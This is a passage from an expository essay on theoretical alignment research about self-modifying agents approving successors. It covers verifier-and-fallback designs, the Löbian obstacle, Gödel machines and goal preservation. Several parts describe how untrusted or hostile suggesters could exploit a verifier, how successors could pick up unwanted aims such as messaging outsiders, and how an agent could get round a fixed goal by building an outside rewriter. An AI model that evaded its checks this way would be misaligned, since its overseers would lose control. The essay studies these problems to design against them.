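2. The suggester receives o and returns either an error or an action a with a supposed proof.
3. The verifier checks whether this is a valid proof, in a fixed theory T, of the sentence EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). This sentence is the target theorem, a term borrowed from Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.
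4. If the proof is valid, the agent performs a. Otherwise, it performs f(o).

If T is sound, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy after every observation, because it either performs the fallback action or performs one that T has proved is no worse. The suggester must return something within a fixed time, since an agent that waited forever for a proposal would never carry out its fallback. The 2014 suggester is a deterministic algorithm, so A0's action depends only on its observation.

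The fallback replaces the default outcome ∅, but the design doesn't require it to be harmless. It only sets the standard that other actions must meet, so a poor fallback sets a low standard. Fallenstein and Soares suggest starting with "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world. They relate the design to Ben Goertzel's aim of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The verifier and fallback are meant to prevent destruction, and the programmers hope the suggester will find something beneficial.

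Comparing utilities also avoids an oddity of the 2013 conditional, which is true of every action that A0 does not perform. EU(o, a) has a value for every action, performed or not, so an action doesn't pass merely because the agent will never take it. But the comparison requires a definition of what an action would be worth if the agent took it. Fallenstein and Soares assume the agent has such a definition and do not supply one.

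### How A1 approves a successor of the same design

Suppose that A1 has observed o and is considering an action a that will leave A0 in its place. A0 has its own suggester, its own fallback policy f₀ and a verifier that accepts proofs in T0. After observing o′, it will perform some action p₀(o′), which is either a verified proposal or the fallback action f₀(o′). Let f₁ be A1's fallback policy, and let EU₁ and EU₀ be the expected utilities at A1's and A0's decisions. A1's suggester has to find a proof in T1 that

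EU₁(o, a) ≥ EU₁(o, f₁(o)).

The proof by Fallenstein and Soares needs three assumptions.

**The action leads to A0.** T1 proves the equation

EU₁(o, a) = P(∗)·v + Σ P(o′)·EU₀(o′, p₀(o′)),

where the sum runs over all possible observations o′. P(o′) is the probability that A0 will observe o′. The symbol ∗ stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which A0 no longer receives an observation and responds with the action that its policy prescribes. Somebody might cut the power, for example, or alter A0's memory. P(∗) is the probability of such a breakdown, and v is the expected utility if it happens. A suggester that found a way around the verifier would also belong here, so A1 still has to account for the risk that its untrusted component escapes.

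The equation also links the two agents' goals, because it requires EU₀, the quantity in A0's target theorems, to measure what A1 values.

**A0's fallback is at least as good as A1's.** T1 proves

P(∗)·v + Σ P(o′)·EU₀(o′, f₀(o′)) ≥ EU₁(o, f₁(o)).

The left side is the value a would have if A0 ignored its suggester and always used its fallback. A1 doesn't expect A0 to do this and uses the value only as a lower bound.

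**A1 trusts A0's theory.** For every formula φ with one free variable, T1 proves "for every n, if T0 proves φ(n), then φ(n)".

From these assumptions, T1 proves the target theorem in four steps:

1. A1 inspects A0's program. For every o′, either A0 performs its fallback action, or T0 proves that EU₀(o′, p₀(o′)) ≥ EU₀(o′, f₀(o′)).
2. If T0 proves this inequality, it is true, because A1 trusts T0. As in Soares's version of the 2013 argument, one instance of the schema covers every observation and action.
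3. If A0 performs its fallback action, the two sides of the inequality are the same number. The inequality therefore holds for every o′.
4. A1 multiplies the inequality for each o′ by P(o′), adds the results and adds P(∗)·v to both sides. The left side is now EU₁(o, a), by the equation. The right side is the floor, which is at least EU₁(o, f₁(o)).

A1 never computes p₀(o′) for any observation, and it needs no information about A0's suggester. A0's suggester can therefore be far more powerful than A1's without making the proof longer. The inequality in step 3 also covers actions in which A0 builds its own successor, so A1 doesn't need a separate argument about later generations.

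Fallenstein and Soares concede, as Yudkowsky does, that formal logic suits source code better than the physical world. It therefore works well for inspecting A0's program in step 1. But the assumptions about the action and the fallback concern what will happen in the world, so T1 can prove them only from the model of the world in the definition of EU₁. If that model is wrong, a valid proof can still lead to a bad decision.

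### A floor of 0.535

Suppose A1's fallback action is worth 0.5. If A1 builds A0 instead, the boundary between agent and environment will break down with probability 0.1, and the expected utility will then be 0.4. Otherwise, A0 will see a red light or a green light, each with probability 0.45. A0's fallback action is worth 0.6 after a red light and 0.5 after a green one.

| What happens next | Probability | Expected utility with A0's fallback | Contribution |
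|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary breaks down | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| A0 sees a red light | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.270 |
| A0 sees a green light | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.535 |

The floor is 0.535, which is more than 0.50, so the assumption about the fallbacks holds. If A1 also trusts T0, it can approve A0.

Verified proposals can only increase A0's value above this minimum. Suppose that after a red light A0's suggester proposes an action worth 0.8, with a valid proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. The contribution from the red light rises from 0.270 to 0.360, and building A0 is worth 0.625. If the suggester proposes a disastrous action with a faulty proof after a green light, the verifier rejects it, A0 uses its fallback, and the contribution stays at 0.225. A1 doesn't know any of this when it decides, so it can prove only that building A0 is worth at least 0.535.

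A0's fallback may be worse than A1's after some observations, because A1 compares their average values. If A0's fallback actions were worth 0.7 after a red light and 0.4 after a green one, the floor would still be 0.535. The verifier is stricter with proposals, since each must be worth at least as much as the fallback given the observation A0 has actually made. A better action after a red light therefore can't make up for a worse one after a green light.

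Because A1 proves nothing about the suggester, it also cannot count a good suggester in A0's favor. If a breakdown were worth 0 instead of 0.4, the floor would drop to 0.495, just below A1's fallback, and the proof would fail, even though the proposal worth 0.8 would bring the real value of building A0 to 0.585. To approve A0 in this case, A1 would have to prove that the suggester will succeed often enough, which would require the knowledge of the suggester that the design was meant to make unnecessary.

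Suppose A1's model is wrong, and the probability of a breakdown is really 0.5, with each light having probability 0.25. A0's fallback policy then yields only 0.475. A1's proof is still valid, but A1 may have given up an action worth 0.50 for a successor worth less.

### Why A0 cannot use A1's theory

The first two assumptions place no restriction on T0, so ideally A1 and A0 would use a single theory T. The diagonal lemma yields a theory that extends ZFC and contains its own soundness schema, but such a theory is inconsistent.

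Löb's theorem shows what this does to the verifier. A1 needs T to prove that, for every observation o′ and action a′,

if T proves EU₀(o′, a′) ≥ EU₀(o′, f₀(o′)), then EU₀(o′, a′) ≥ EU₀(o′, f₀(o′)).

By Löb's theorem, T then proves outright that the inequality holds for every observation and action, so that no action is ever worse than the fallback. The verifier would then accept anything that came with this proof. After a red light, A0 could take an action worth 0, because T would prove that 0 is at least 0.6. Full trust in one's own theory also permits a less obvious error that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever because it always trusts its next version to make sure it gets done.

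If T is ZFC, the trust assumption is false, but the consequence is less drastic. In the example, A1 has no proof that building A0 is worth at least 0.535, so it takes its own fallback and gets 0.50.

A1 could still approve the same successor with its suggester removed. That successor always performs f₀(o′), so A1 can show from the equation alone, without trusting any theory, that building it is worth exactly 0.535. A1 can therefore approve a successor that follows a fixed policy, but not one that follows the same policy except when it has proved that another action is at least as good. If A1 builds the successor without a suggester, its line of successors can no longer improve.

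The tower of theories over ZFC restores the trust assumption, but only for finitely many rewrites. To show that all its levels are consistent, Fallenstein and Soares assume ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove that a set of that size exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

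### Adding up utility over time

The consistency sequence C₀, C₁, C₂, ... allows an endless line of successors, but each theory proves the next one sound only for Π1 statements. The original target theorem need not be Π1, because it compares two numbers that can be defined in any way the language of set theory allows, and there may be no calculation that would expose a false comparison. Fallenstein and Soares therefore replace the single number EU(o, a) with a sum over future timesteps.

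Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives at timestep t if it now performs a. Each timestep has a weight γₜ, called a discount factor, and the weights have a finite total c. The new target theorem compares the weighted sums:

γ₀·EU(o, a, 0) + γ₁·EU(o, a, 1) + … ≥ γ₀·EU(o, f(o), 0) + γ₁·EU(o, f(o), 1) + …

Both sums are infinite, so one cannot simply calculate them and compare. But one can bound them after finitely many steps. For the proposed action, add up the utility through timestep N and assume that every later timestep will bring the maximum utility of 1. The true sum cannot be higher than this. For the fallback, add up the utility through timestep M and assume that nothing follows. The true sum cannot be lower. The target theorem is equivalent to the statement that, for every N and M,

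(the proposal's sum through N) + (the total weight after N) ≥ (the fallback's sum through M).

If the proposal is at least as good as the fallback, every upper bound on its sum is at least as large as every lower bound on the fallback's sum. Conversely, if this inequality holds for every N and M, the proposal is at least as good, because the bounds approach the true sums as N and M grow.

The new statement is Π1 if the weights, their total c and the utilities at each timestep are all rational numbers that a program can compute. The program can then find the total weight after N by subtracting the weights through N from c, so it can check the statement for any given N and M with a finite calculation. If the statement is false, this check fails for some N and M.

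For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The fallback gives a utility of 0.5 at every timestep, so its weighted sum is 0.5. A proposed plan gives nothing for two timesteps and then a utility of 1 forever. After two timesteps, the remaining weights add up to only 0.25, while the fallback has already earned 0.375. Two timesteps are therefore enough to refute the target theorem for this plan.

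Another fallback plan yields a utility of 0 for one timestep and 1 at every timestep after that. Its sum is exactly 0.5, so the target theorem is true. The partial sums are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, never exceeding 0.5. The verifier can't rule out a later failure by checking any finite number of these cases, so the suggester has to supply a proof that covers all of them.

The target theorem is Π1 because it says "at least". A finite calculation can confirm that one sum is strictly greater than another, but if the two are equal, no finite calculation can refute that claim, because the bounds only draw closer together. So a target theorem that required strict improvement would be Σ1, and the consistency sequence would not be enough. Programmers who wanted each rewrite to bring an improvement could instead require a fixed margin, such as "better by at least 0.01", which is again a Π1 statement.

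Suppose A1 reasons in Cₙ and A0 in Cₙ₊₁. Since the target theorem is now Π1, if A0 proves such a theorem about an action, A1 can conclude that the action really is at least as good as A0's fallback. The self-modification proof requires A1 to trust A0 only this far. Fallenstein and Soares report that a result like the earlier one follows, but they omit the details for lack of space. A0 can approve an agent in Cₙ₊₂ in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

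A0 begins one timestep later than A1, so it has to use the weights that remain. If each weight is half the one before, A0 could instead restart the list, because the remaining weights have the same proportions as the original ones. But suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which also add up to 1. The first of the remaining weights is twice the second, whereas the first weight in the original list is three times the second. If A0 restarted the list from 1/2, it would rank some plans differently from A1, and A1 could no longer prove the equation that links their utilities.

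Discounting makes pressing the button later worth less than pressing it now, so a discounted goal can replace the unsuitable goal "the button is eventually pressed". For example, the agent could receive a utility of 1 at every timestep from the moment the button is pressed. With the halving weights, pressing it now is then worth 1, and pressing it one timestep later is worth 0.5. An agent whose fallback is to press the button now will not find a proof that waiting is as good.

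The same weights, however, give the distant future very little weight. Everything after the first eleven timesteps is worth less than 0.0005 in total, so an action that raised utility by 0.001 in the first timestep would pass the verifier even if it destroyed everything of value after the eleventh. Slower discounting makes this cutoff later but cannot remove it, because the weights must have a finite sum. Fallenstein's goal "do not destroy the world" is also Π1 and treats all times equally, but it cannot be used to rank one safe future above another.

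An agent must move from Cₙ to Cₙ₊₁ even if it wants to change nothing. Staying the same is an action like any other in this model, and A1 cannot use the proof to approve a next version that still reasons in Cₙ. A1 could instead make "stay the same" its fallback, which requires no proof. But it would then have to compare every proposal with what its unchanged program would achieve, and Fallenstein and Soares found that their proof fails for Gödel machines at this comparison.

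## Why expected-utility maximizers fail to tile and agents with a fallback can

An agent of the 2014 design may perform any action that provably does at least as well as its fallback. An expected-utility maximizer instead performs the available action with the highest expected utility, as standard decision theory recommends. A maximizer has difficulty approving successors, and some of this difficulty would remain even if every theory could trust itself.

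### What a maximizer has to know

Suppose A1 and A0 both maximize the same utility function, and A1 is deciding whether to build A0. The value of building A0 depends on what A0 will do. The textbook way to work this out is backward induction. A1 starts with the last decision, calculates the best action for every possible observation, uses the results to evaluate the decision before it, and works back to the present. With ten possible observations and ten possible actions at each decision, five decisions give 10^10 possible histories. By the end, A1 has done all of A0's thinking in advance, because it has calculated what A0 would do in every situation.

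This violates the Vingean principle, under which A1 may refer to A0's actions only inside quantifiers. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares write that the whole framework of expected utility maximization fails to reflect the principle, although it is the common model of a rational agent. They prefer to study agents that reason about successors by formal proof, which they consider the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they doubt that real agents would rely on proofs alone.

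A1 could reason more abstractly. If A0 is a maximizer, then after any observation, its choice is worth at least as much as every other action. This argument is consistent with the Vingean principle and gives A1 a lower bound on the value of A0's choice. For example, if A1 knows of an action worth 0.6 after a red light, it can conclude that A0's choice after a red light is worth at least 0.6.

The argument assumes that A0 finds the best action. With unlimited computing power it would, but a real machine has to stop searching at some point. Suppose A0 performs b only if T0 proves that no other action is better. If A1 trusts T0, it knows that whatever A0 proves is true, but not that A0 will find a proof. Say A0 has three actions, worth 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If its search succeeds, it gets 0.9. If the search fails, the maximizing rule doesn't select any action, and A1 has no value to enter for this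 case. A1 would have to estimate how often the search succeeds, which depends on how good the search is.

A lower bound is also not enough for A1's own decision, because a maximizer has to rank all its alternatives. In the earlier example, A1 could prove that building A0 was worth at least 0.535. Suppose it could instead build B0, which has a different suggester and the same risk of a breakdown, and could prove that B0 was worth at least 0.52. A0 may still be the worse choice, since B0's suggester may be much better. A1 knows only that no utility exceeds 1, so with a breakdown contributing 0.04, B0 could be worth as much as 0.94. To prove that A0 is at least as good, A1 would have to raise A0's lower bound or reduce B0's upper bound until the two met, which requires knowing what the suggesters will find. Every further design that A1 could build adds another comparison.

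An agent could choose the action with the highest proven lower bound on its value, rather than the highest true value. AIXI(t,l), Marcus Hutter's version of AIXI for limited computing time, does something similar. According to Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, AIXI(t,l) first searches all proofs up to some length L and keeps the programs that provably predict a correct lower bound on their own future reward. In each later cycle, it runs all of these programs and acts on the one with the highest self-rating. The set-up takes on the order of L·2^L steps, and each cycle takes on the order of t·2^l, where l is the maximum program length and t is the time limit for each program. AIXI(t,l) can't change its own proof searcher, so it never has to approve a replacement for it.

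An agent that chooses successors by their floors favors the ones that are easy to predict. It would choose a successor with no suggester and a fixed policy worth exactly 0.54 over A0, whose floor is 0.535, even when A0's verified proposal makes A0 worth 0.625.

These reasons explain why the obvious proofs fail, but they don't prove that maximizers can't tile. In a small enough world, a maximizer can approve a copy of itself by backward induction, so an impossibility theorem would at least have to exclude parents that can foresee what their offspring will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) criticize the framework for what it leaves out, but they don't present this as an impossibility theorem. There are also positive results under other assumptions. For example, the forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* argues for the claim in its title from axioms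 about agents that choose among lotteries over outcomes.

### What a fallback changes

If A0's search fails, A0 performs its fallback action, which A1 can evaluate without knowing anything about the search. This evaluation supplies the value that is missing when A0 is a maximizer.

A fallback also leaves A1 with only one comparison to make. A1 must prove that building A0 is worth at least as much as its own fallback. To do this without calculating either value, it needs a lower bound on the value of building A0 and an upper bound on the value of the fallback. If the fallback is "do nothing" or some other simple routine, A1 can find the upper bound without guessing what an intelligent search might discover. A1 no longer has to compare A0 with B0, so if its suggester comes up with a proof for B0 first, A1 may build B0 even if A0 would have been better.

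The Löbian obstacle remains, because A1 still has to trust T0 about the proposals that A0 verifies. Without that trust, the floor in the earlier example drops from 0.535 to the 0.04 that a breakdown contributes.

A fallback also does not prevent the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. The agent can either press, which is worth 1, or wait. Waiting leaves the agent and its situation unchanged at the next timestep, so they define the value of waiting as the value of whatever the agent does then. The fallback is to press.

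If the agent trusts proofs in its own theory, it can reason that at the next timestep it will either press the button, which is its fallback, or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Because it trusts such a proof, it concludes that the outcome is worth at least 1 either way, so it may wait now. It reasons the same way at every later timestep and never presses the button.

If the agent reasons in ZFC instead, this argument fails and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore say the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the problem, and they want any remedy for the obstacle to avoid bringing back the endless waiting. They also report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which gets around the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, runs into almost the same paradox.

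### A suggester that knows the coin

Probability causes a problem unrelated to Löb's theorem. Logical proof is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion still follows when premises are added. If T0 proves that writing 2 and 6 earns 20 dollars, learning who proposed these numbers, or why, can't undo the proof. Probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic, because learning one more fact can change an action's expected value from high to low.

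Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 example uses a coin. An action b pays 50 dollars if the coin has landed heads and 10 dollars if it has landed tails. A0 may perform any action with an expected payment of at least 20 dollars. A0 hasn't seen the coin, so it calculates

½ · 50 + ½ · 10 = 30 dollars,

and b passes. But the suggester knows how the coin has landed and proposes b only on tails. So whenever A0 performs b, it earns 10 dollars.

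A0's arithmetic is correct, and A0 is right that the coin is fair, but A1 would be wrong to argue as before that whatever A0 performs meets the standard. A0 has verified what b is worth given A0's own information, while A1 needs to know what b is worth in the cases where A0 actually performs it, and the suggester determines which cases those are. This distinction makes no difference with a proof of does(b) → (∅ or G), because the conditional is true in every case.

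A fallback does not help either. Suppose that A0 has a fallback that always pays 20 dollars. On heads the suggester stays silent and A0 earns 20 dollars. On tails A0 accepts b and earns 10. Its average is 15 dollars, less than the 20 it would earn without a suggester, even though every proposal it accepted seemed worth 10 dollars more than the fallback. A suggester that proposed b only on heads would raise the average to 35 dollars.

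The 2014 design avoids this problem because its suggester receives only the observation o, which the agent also receives. The suggester's choice of proposal therefore can't reveal anything more about the coin. A1 can then average over A0's observations, as the self-modification proof requires.

However, denying the suggester extra observations may not be enough if the agent has limited computing power. Suppose "heads" means that some distant digit of π is even. In the 2014 model, b has one definite value because the digit is mathematically determined, and a sound theory can't prove that b is better than it is. But an agent without time to calculate the digit might treat it as a fair coin. A suggester with a faster processor could calculate it and propose b only when the digit is odd.

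The obvious fix is for A0 to calculate the value of b given that the suggester has proposed it. If A0 knows how the suggester behaves, it concludes that the coin shows tails, values b at 10 dollars and rejects it.

This works in the example, but A0 now needs a probabilistic model of its suggester. Suppose that A0 thinks the suggester is equally likely to be hostile, proposing b only on tails, or ignorant, proposing b every time. A proposal then comes with heads in a quarter of all cases and with tails in half of them. Given a proposal, the probability of heads is 1/3, and b is worth

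⅓ · 50 + ⅔ · 10 ≈ 23.3 dollars.

This is above the standard, so A0 accepts b. If the suggester is hostile, A0 earns 10 dollars, as it did without the patch.

A1 also has to agree with A0 about the suggester. If A1 knows the suggester is hostile and A0 thinks it may be ignorant, A1 can't approve A0, even though A0 applies the patched criterion correctly. For A1's argument to work in general, A0 must take into account everything relevant that A1 knows. The patch therefore loses the main advantage of an untrusted suggester, and it seems to be only a repair for cases where someone already understands the suggester well.

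### Satisficers and meliorizers

A0 in the coin example is a satisficer, which means it accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a fixed standard that the programmers chose. It compares each action only with that standard, so it doesn't need to rank the alternatives.

A satisficer still needs a default action to fall back on. If A1's standard is 20 dollars, and A0 earns nothing when it fails to find a suitable action, A1 can't prove that building A0 meets the standard. Even if A1 fully trusts A0's theory, it would need to know how often A0 fails. The proof works if A0's default also earns at least 20 dollars, but then the programmers must already have a default that is good enough.

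Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raise the more serious objection that a satisficer may randomize into disaster once it has met its standard. Suppose the standard is an expected utility of 0.9 and the agent has found a plan that is certain to give a utility of 1. It could carry out the plan, or it could build a device that carries out the plan with probability 0.9 and destroys everything, for a utility of 0, with probability 0.1. Building the device has an expected utility of 0.9, so both actions meet the standard, and the criterion does not favor either one.

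Raising the standard to 0.99 reduces the permitted risk to one in a hundred, but if the best available plan is worth only 0.95, the agent could then do nothing. So the programmers would have to know roughly how well the agent can do before they switch it on. A hostile suggester makes the weakness worse because it can look for the most damaging action the standard permits.

A meliorizer accepts any action that is better than its current plan, so its standard changes with the plan. If its current plan is worth 0.5, it may accept the device, which is worth 0.9. Once it has adopted the plan worth 1, it rejects the device. An agent with a fallback is a meliorizer in a slightly weaker sense, since its proposals only have to be at least as good as the fallback.

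Meliorizers may settle for too little. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and the agent settles for saving 1,000 people. This is an enormous improvement if everyone would otherwise die, and it may be easy to prove. A plan to deflect the asteroid might have saved everyone, but the criterion doesn't require the agent to look for one.

How much harm this does depends on whether the agent can still switch to a better plan after starting the first. Suppose it starts preparing a shelter for 1,000 people while its suggester keeps working. If the suggester later proposes deflecting the asteroid, that plan can replace the shelter. But if the shelter uses up the only rocket fuel, accepting it rules out deflecting the asteroid. The agent can make this mistake even with a valid proof that the shelter is better than nothing. To avoid it, the agent would have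 to compare the shelter with what it might achieve by continuing to search.

### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes this comparison. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber 2009) describes it as a computer whose initial program p has two parts. One part deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. The proof search's axioms describe the hardware, the resources computation uses, what the programmers know about the environment, the utility function and p itself.

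The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which tries to produce a new program, called switchprog, together with a proof. These small programs can add a line to a proof only through fixed instructions, such as one that inserts an axiom and one that applies a rule of logic, so an invalid step can't get in. When the last line of a proof is the target theorem, and there is still time to act on it, the machine hands control to switchprog. Switchprog may then rewrite all of p, including the proof searcher. The target theorem has the form

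u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps running p, which keeps searching for better programs. The right side of the inequality therefore includes the value of everything the machine might find later. In the asteroid example, the machine would need a proof that starting on the shelter now is better than continuing to search, not just better than doing nothing.

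Schmidhuber calls the resulting guarantee the global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another switch. The proof is short because the target theorem already states that switching has higher utility than not switching, and not switching includes all the later alternatives. This is a narrow sense of "optimal", since the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a good program or ever switch. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove.

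Consistent axioms are enough for the theorem in a computable world where the machine has a known maximum lifetime. Without such a limit, the axioms have to be sound, which is a stronger assumption.

In the terms of the 2014 design, a Gödel machine is an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. This makes both sides of the target theorem hard to handle. The left side is the value of switching, and the machine needs a lower bound on it. If switchprog installs another Gödel machine with the same axioms, that bound depends on trust in those axioms, and the machine runs into the Löbian obstacle. One proof of a target theorem covers all later rewrites that the switch affects, which Schmidhuber counts as a strength. But the machine must then evaluate rewrites that its successor will base on proofs nobody has found yet.

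On the right side, the machine needs an upper bound on the value of continuing as it is. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it can't find one because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, they would prove every target theorem, and the machine might accept any program its searcher happened to produce, which could be the best program possible. The machine has no reason to expect this, but it can't prove that it won't happen. So it can't prove that switching is strictly better than continuing.

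Schmidhuber also describes a version of the target theorem that replaces "better than" with "at least as good as". This helps an agent with a simple fallback, but it does little to answer Fallenstein and Soares's argument. If continuing without switching might turn out to be as good as running the best possible program, the agent has to prove that switching is that good too.

A Gödel machine can sometimes prove that an action is strictly better than its fallback. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the machine earns the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. The machine's initial program is AIXI(t,l), which would first spend a very long time on its set-up phase and earn nothing. A short proof can show that pressing the lever now is better. This is provable because no program can do better than press the lever, and because tracing a few steps of the set-up phase is enough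 to show a loss that can't be made up later. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent makes its decision in a single timestep, so it loses no reward to set-up. Their conclusion that a Gödel machine can't prove any action strictly better than its fallback is therefore too strong for Schmidhuber's original, but it still applies to the ordinary case, in which the machine has found a good program and can't show that it is the best.

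Schmidhuber's other example looks more promising for self-improvement. He writes that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are. The natural argument is that the new machine will do everything the old one would have done, but sooner. This argument compares the two machines step by step, so it requires neither a floor nor a ceiling.

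But doing the same things sooner is an improvement only if they are worth doing. If the axioms were inconsistent, the search might end in a disastrous rewrite, and a faster search would reach it sooner. To complete the argument, the machine has to rule this out, but it can't do so by proving its axioms consistent. If its lifetime is limited, it only has to rule out contradictions it could reach in that time. This is a finite task, though it may take far too long to carry out.

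A programmer could make the right side manageable by replacing "go on running p" with a fixed routine that doesn't search. The machine would then be an ordinary agent with a fallback, and it could prove improvements much more easily. It could also accept the shelter for 1,000 people as soon as it proved that the shelter was better than the routine.

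## Keeping the goal and keeping the trust

A critic in the discussion under the 2013 announcement doubted that a real AI would change itself in many small steps. The critic argued that someone who wanted very long arms would grow new ones in a laboratory and swap them in rather than graft slivers of tissue onto the old ones. A defender of the paper replied that a self-modification of any size should not force an agent to change the mathematics it believes in or, worse, its goals. A line of agents can preserve one of these without preserving the other.

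A line of agents preserves its goal if every agent pursues the same goal G. It preserves trust if every agent can justify building the next one, and the theories they use to do so never fall below some fixed strength.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity, and so defines trust without referring to proof. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves in this sense, even when it could make changes that remove the properties. Demski and colleagues add that a desirable property rarely tiles on its own. Any argument that an agent will keep its goal relies on other features of the agent, such as the theory it reasons in. If later versions lose those features, the argument no longer applies to them, even if they still have the goal.

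### Lines that keep one and lose the other

In the finite tower of theories, successors keep the same goal but eventually lose the ability to approve successors of their own. An agent that starts at level 7 and its seven successors all act on proofs of "∅ or G", with the same G, so comparing only their goals would show no difference between them. The last agent can still solve the register puzzle, but it cannot approve a design for a faster agent with exactly the same goal.

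The reverse can happen when an offspring picks up an extra aim, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a barnacle. Let B be the extra aim, and let A0 perform b only if

T0 ⊢ does(b) → (∅ or (G and B)).

Whenever "∅ or (G and B)" is true, "∅ or G" is true too. So if A1 trusts T0, it can approve A0 by the usual argument, even though A0's goal now differs from its own. For example, B might be "the first register doesn't hold the larger number". A0 may then write 2 and 6, but not 6 and 2. A1 is indifferent to the order, so this restriction doesn't matter to it.

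Under this criterion, successors can gain barnacles but can't lose them. A0 can't approve an offspring that pursues G alone, because that offspring might write 6 and 2, which would satisfy neither ∅ nor "G and B". But A0 can approve an offspring with a further aim, such as "the first register doesn't hold the smaller number". Together, the two added aims require the registers to hold equal numbers, and no two equal numbers solve the puzzle. That offspring and any successor it approves can therefore never write anything, so a line that began by solving the puzzle now leaves the registers alone, even though every approval was correct.

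A barnacle can also be something the builders would dislike, such as sending a message to an outsider. A1's proof would still be valid, because it only concerns "∅ or G".

In the 2014 design, a barnacle could be an extra test that proposals must pass before A0 acts on them. A1 can approve such an A0, because A1's proof doesn't depend on how many proposals pass. If the barnacle instead changes the utilities that A0 compares, the proof fails, because A0's utilities no longer measure what A1 values.

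A line of agents may preserve both the goal and trust and still achieve nothing. Suppose that each agent reasons in the next theory of the consistency sequence, builds a faster successor and never touches the registers. All the agents have the same goal, their theories are sound, and every approval is valid. "∅ or G" is true because the registers are never touched, but no agent earns the 20 dollars.

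An endless series of approvals also doesn't show that the agents reason correctly. The agents in Herreshoff's guarded soundness sequence can keep the goal of eventually switching off an alarm and approve one another forever, yet never switch it off because of their false belief about ZF.

### Hard-wiring the goal

If the programmers made the goal unchangeable and let the agent rewrite other parts of its program, they would still have to protect the verifier and the theory. The sentence "the payment is 20 dollars" affects the agent's behaviour only through other parts of the program, such as the verifier and the axioms about what earns a payment. Suppose a rewrite leaves the sentence alone but replaces these axioms with ones under which writing 3 and 3 pays 20 dollars. The new agent will lose 1,000 dollars while pursuing the same goal.

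A more careful proposal splits the criterion of action into two rules:

- The agent performs an ordinary action b only if T ⊢ does(b) → (∅ or G).
- The agent rewrites itself only if T proves that the new version contains these same two rules, with the same T and the same G.

The rule for rewriting avoids the Löbian obstacle because A1 only has to establish what the new program contains, which it can do by inspection, and never has to infer that what T proves is true. A1 can therefore approve a version with a much better proof search, which can approve another, and so on forever in a single sound theory. One reader proposed almost exactly this rule in response to the 2013 paper, and asked whether its drawback, that the agents could never improve their logic, was too severe.

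This rule keeps the goal fixed, but it does so by giving up trust. A1 concludes only that A0 will follow the same rules, not that A0's actions will lead to "∅ or G". The programmers can draw that further conclusion because they believe that T is sound.

The program in *Working through a small tiling result* also has separate rules for accepting chocolate and for accepting a successor. A commenter suspected that the program's self-referential definition of a good successor would have many different solutions. A program using one solution would then trust its exact copies but not programs using another, which is also the weakness of quining. The commenter soon withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. The program can even accept successors that use the stricter definition of "good" that the post tries first, so a special rule for successors can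 allow far more than exact copies.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that the agent could build an outside machine to rewrite it. As with quining, the special rule doesn't cover this, because building the machine is an ordinary action.

Suppose first that the machine would install an improved version that contains both rules. The agent could make this change directly, with its own instructions. But to build the machine, it must prove that the result will be "∅ or G", which requires trusting the new version's proofs in T. Löb's theorem rules out that trust, so the agent can't build the machine, even though the result would be the same.

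Now suppose the machine would erase the agent and install a short routine that writes 2 and 6 and then stops. The agent can easily prove in T that this earns 20 dollars, so it may build the machine. The agent could not have installed the routine directly, because the routine doesn't contain the two rules. The outcome here is good, but the supposedly permanent goal is gone, and the rule meant to protect it never applied.

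Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's single criterion, the agent does not have to recognise which of the machines it might start will later alter it, or which new machines count as its successors. It would have to do both if the special rule were extended to every action that ends in a rewrite. In their example, an agent that wants a road to a city might attach stronger arms to itself to lift the paving stones. This amounts to building a new creature with similar goals and stronger arms, then letting it take the agent's place.

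In the project description *seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski gives a more practical reason not to rely on locks. Demski argues that if an AI would remove its safety constraints when given the chance, its makers are effectively fighting it, because they have to keep denying it that chance. It therefore seems wise to design constraints that the system would choose to keep, even if nobody plans to let it modify itself.

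A commenter on *seeking collaborators* preferred to assume that the top level of a learning algorithm stays fixed, while the AI it trains may become very powerful. This might make it easier to argue that the AI ends up with desirable properties. Demski replied that without knowing what algorithm the system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. Fixing the top level would not determine what those agents do, just as fixing an agent's goal in memory does not determine what its machines do.

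### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's notion of assertibility offers a weaker kind of trust than belief in a theory's soundness. When the assistant reports a proof of P, the machine concludes only that P is assertible, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification.

Weaver adds this notion to arithmetic with a short list of axioms. The ones that matter most here are:

- If P, then P is assertible. Weaver calls this capture.
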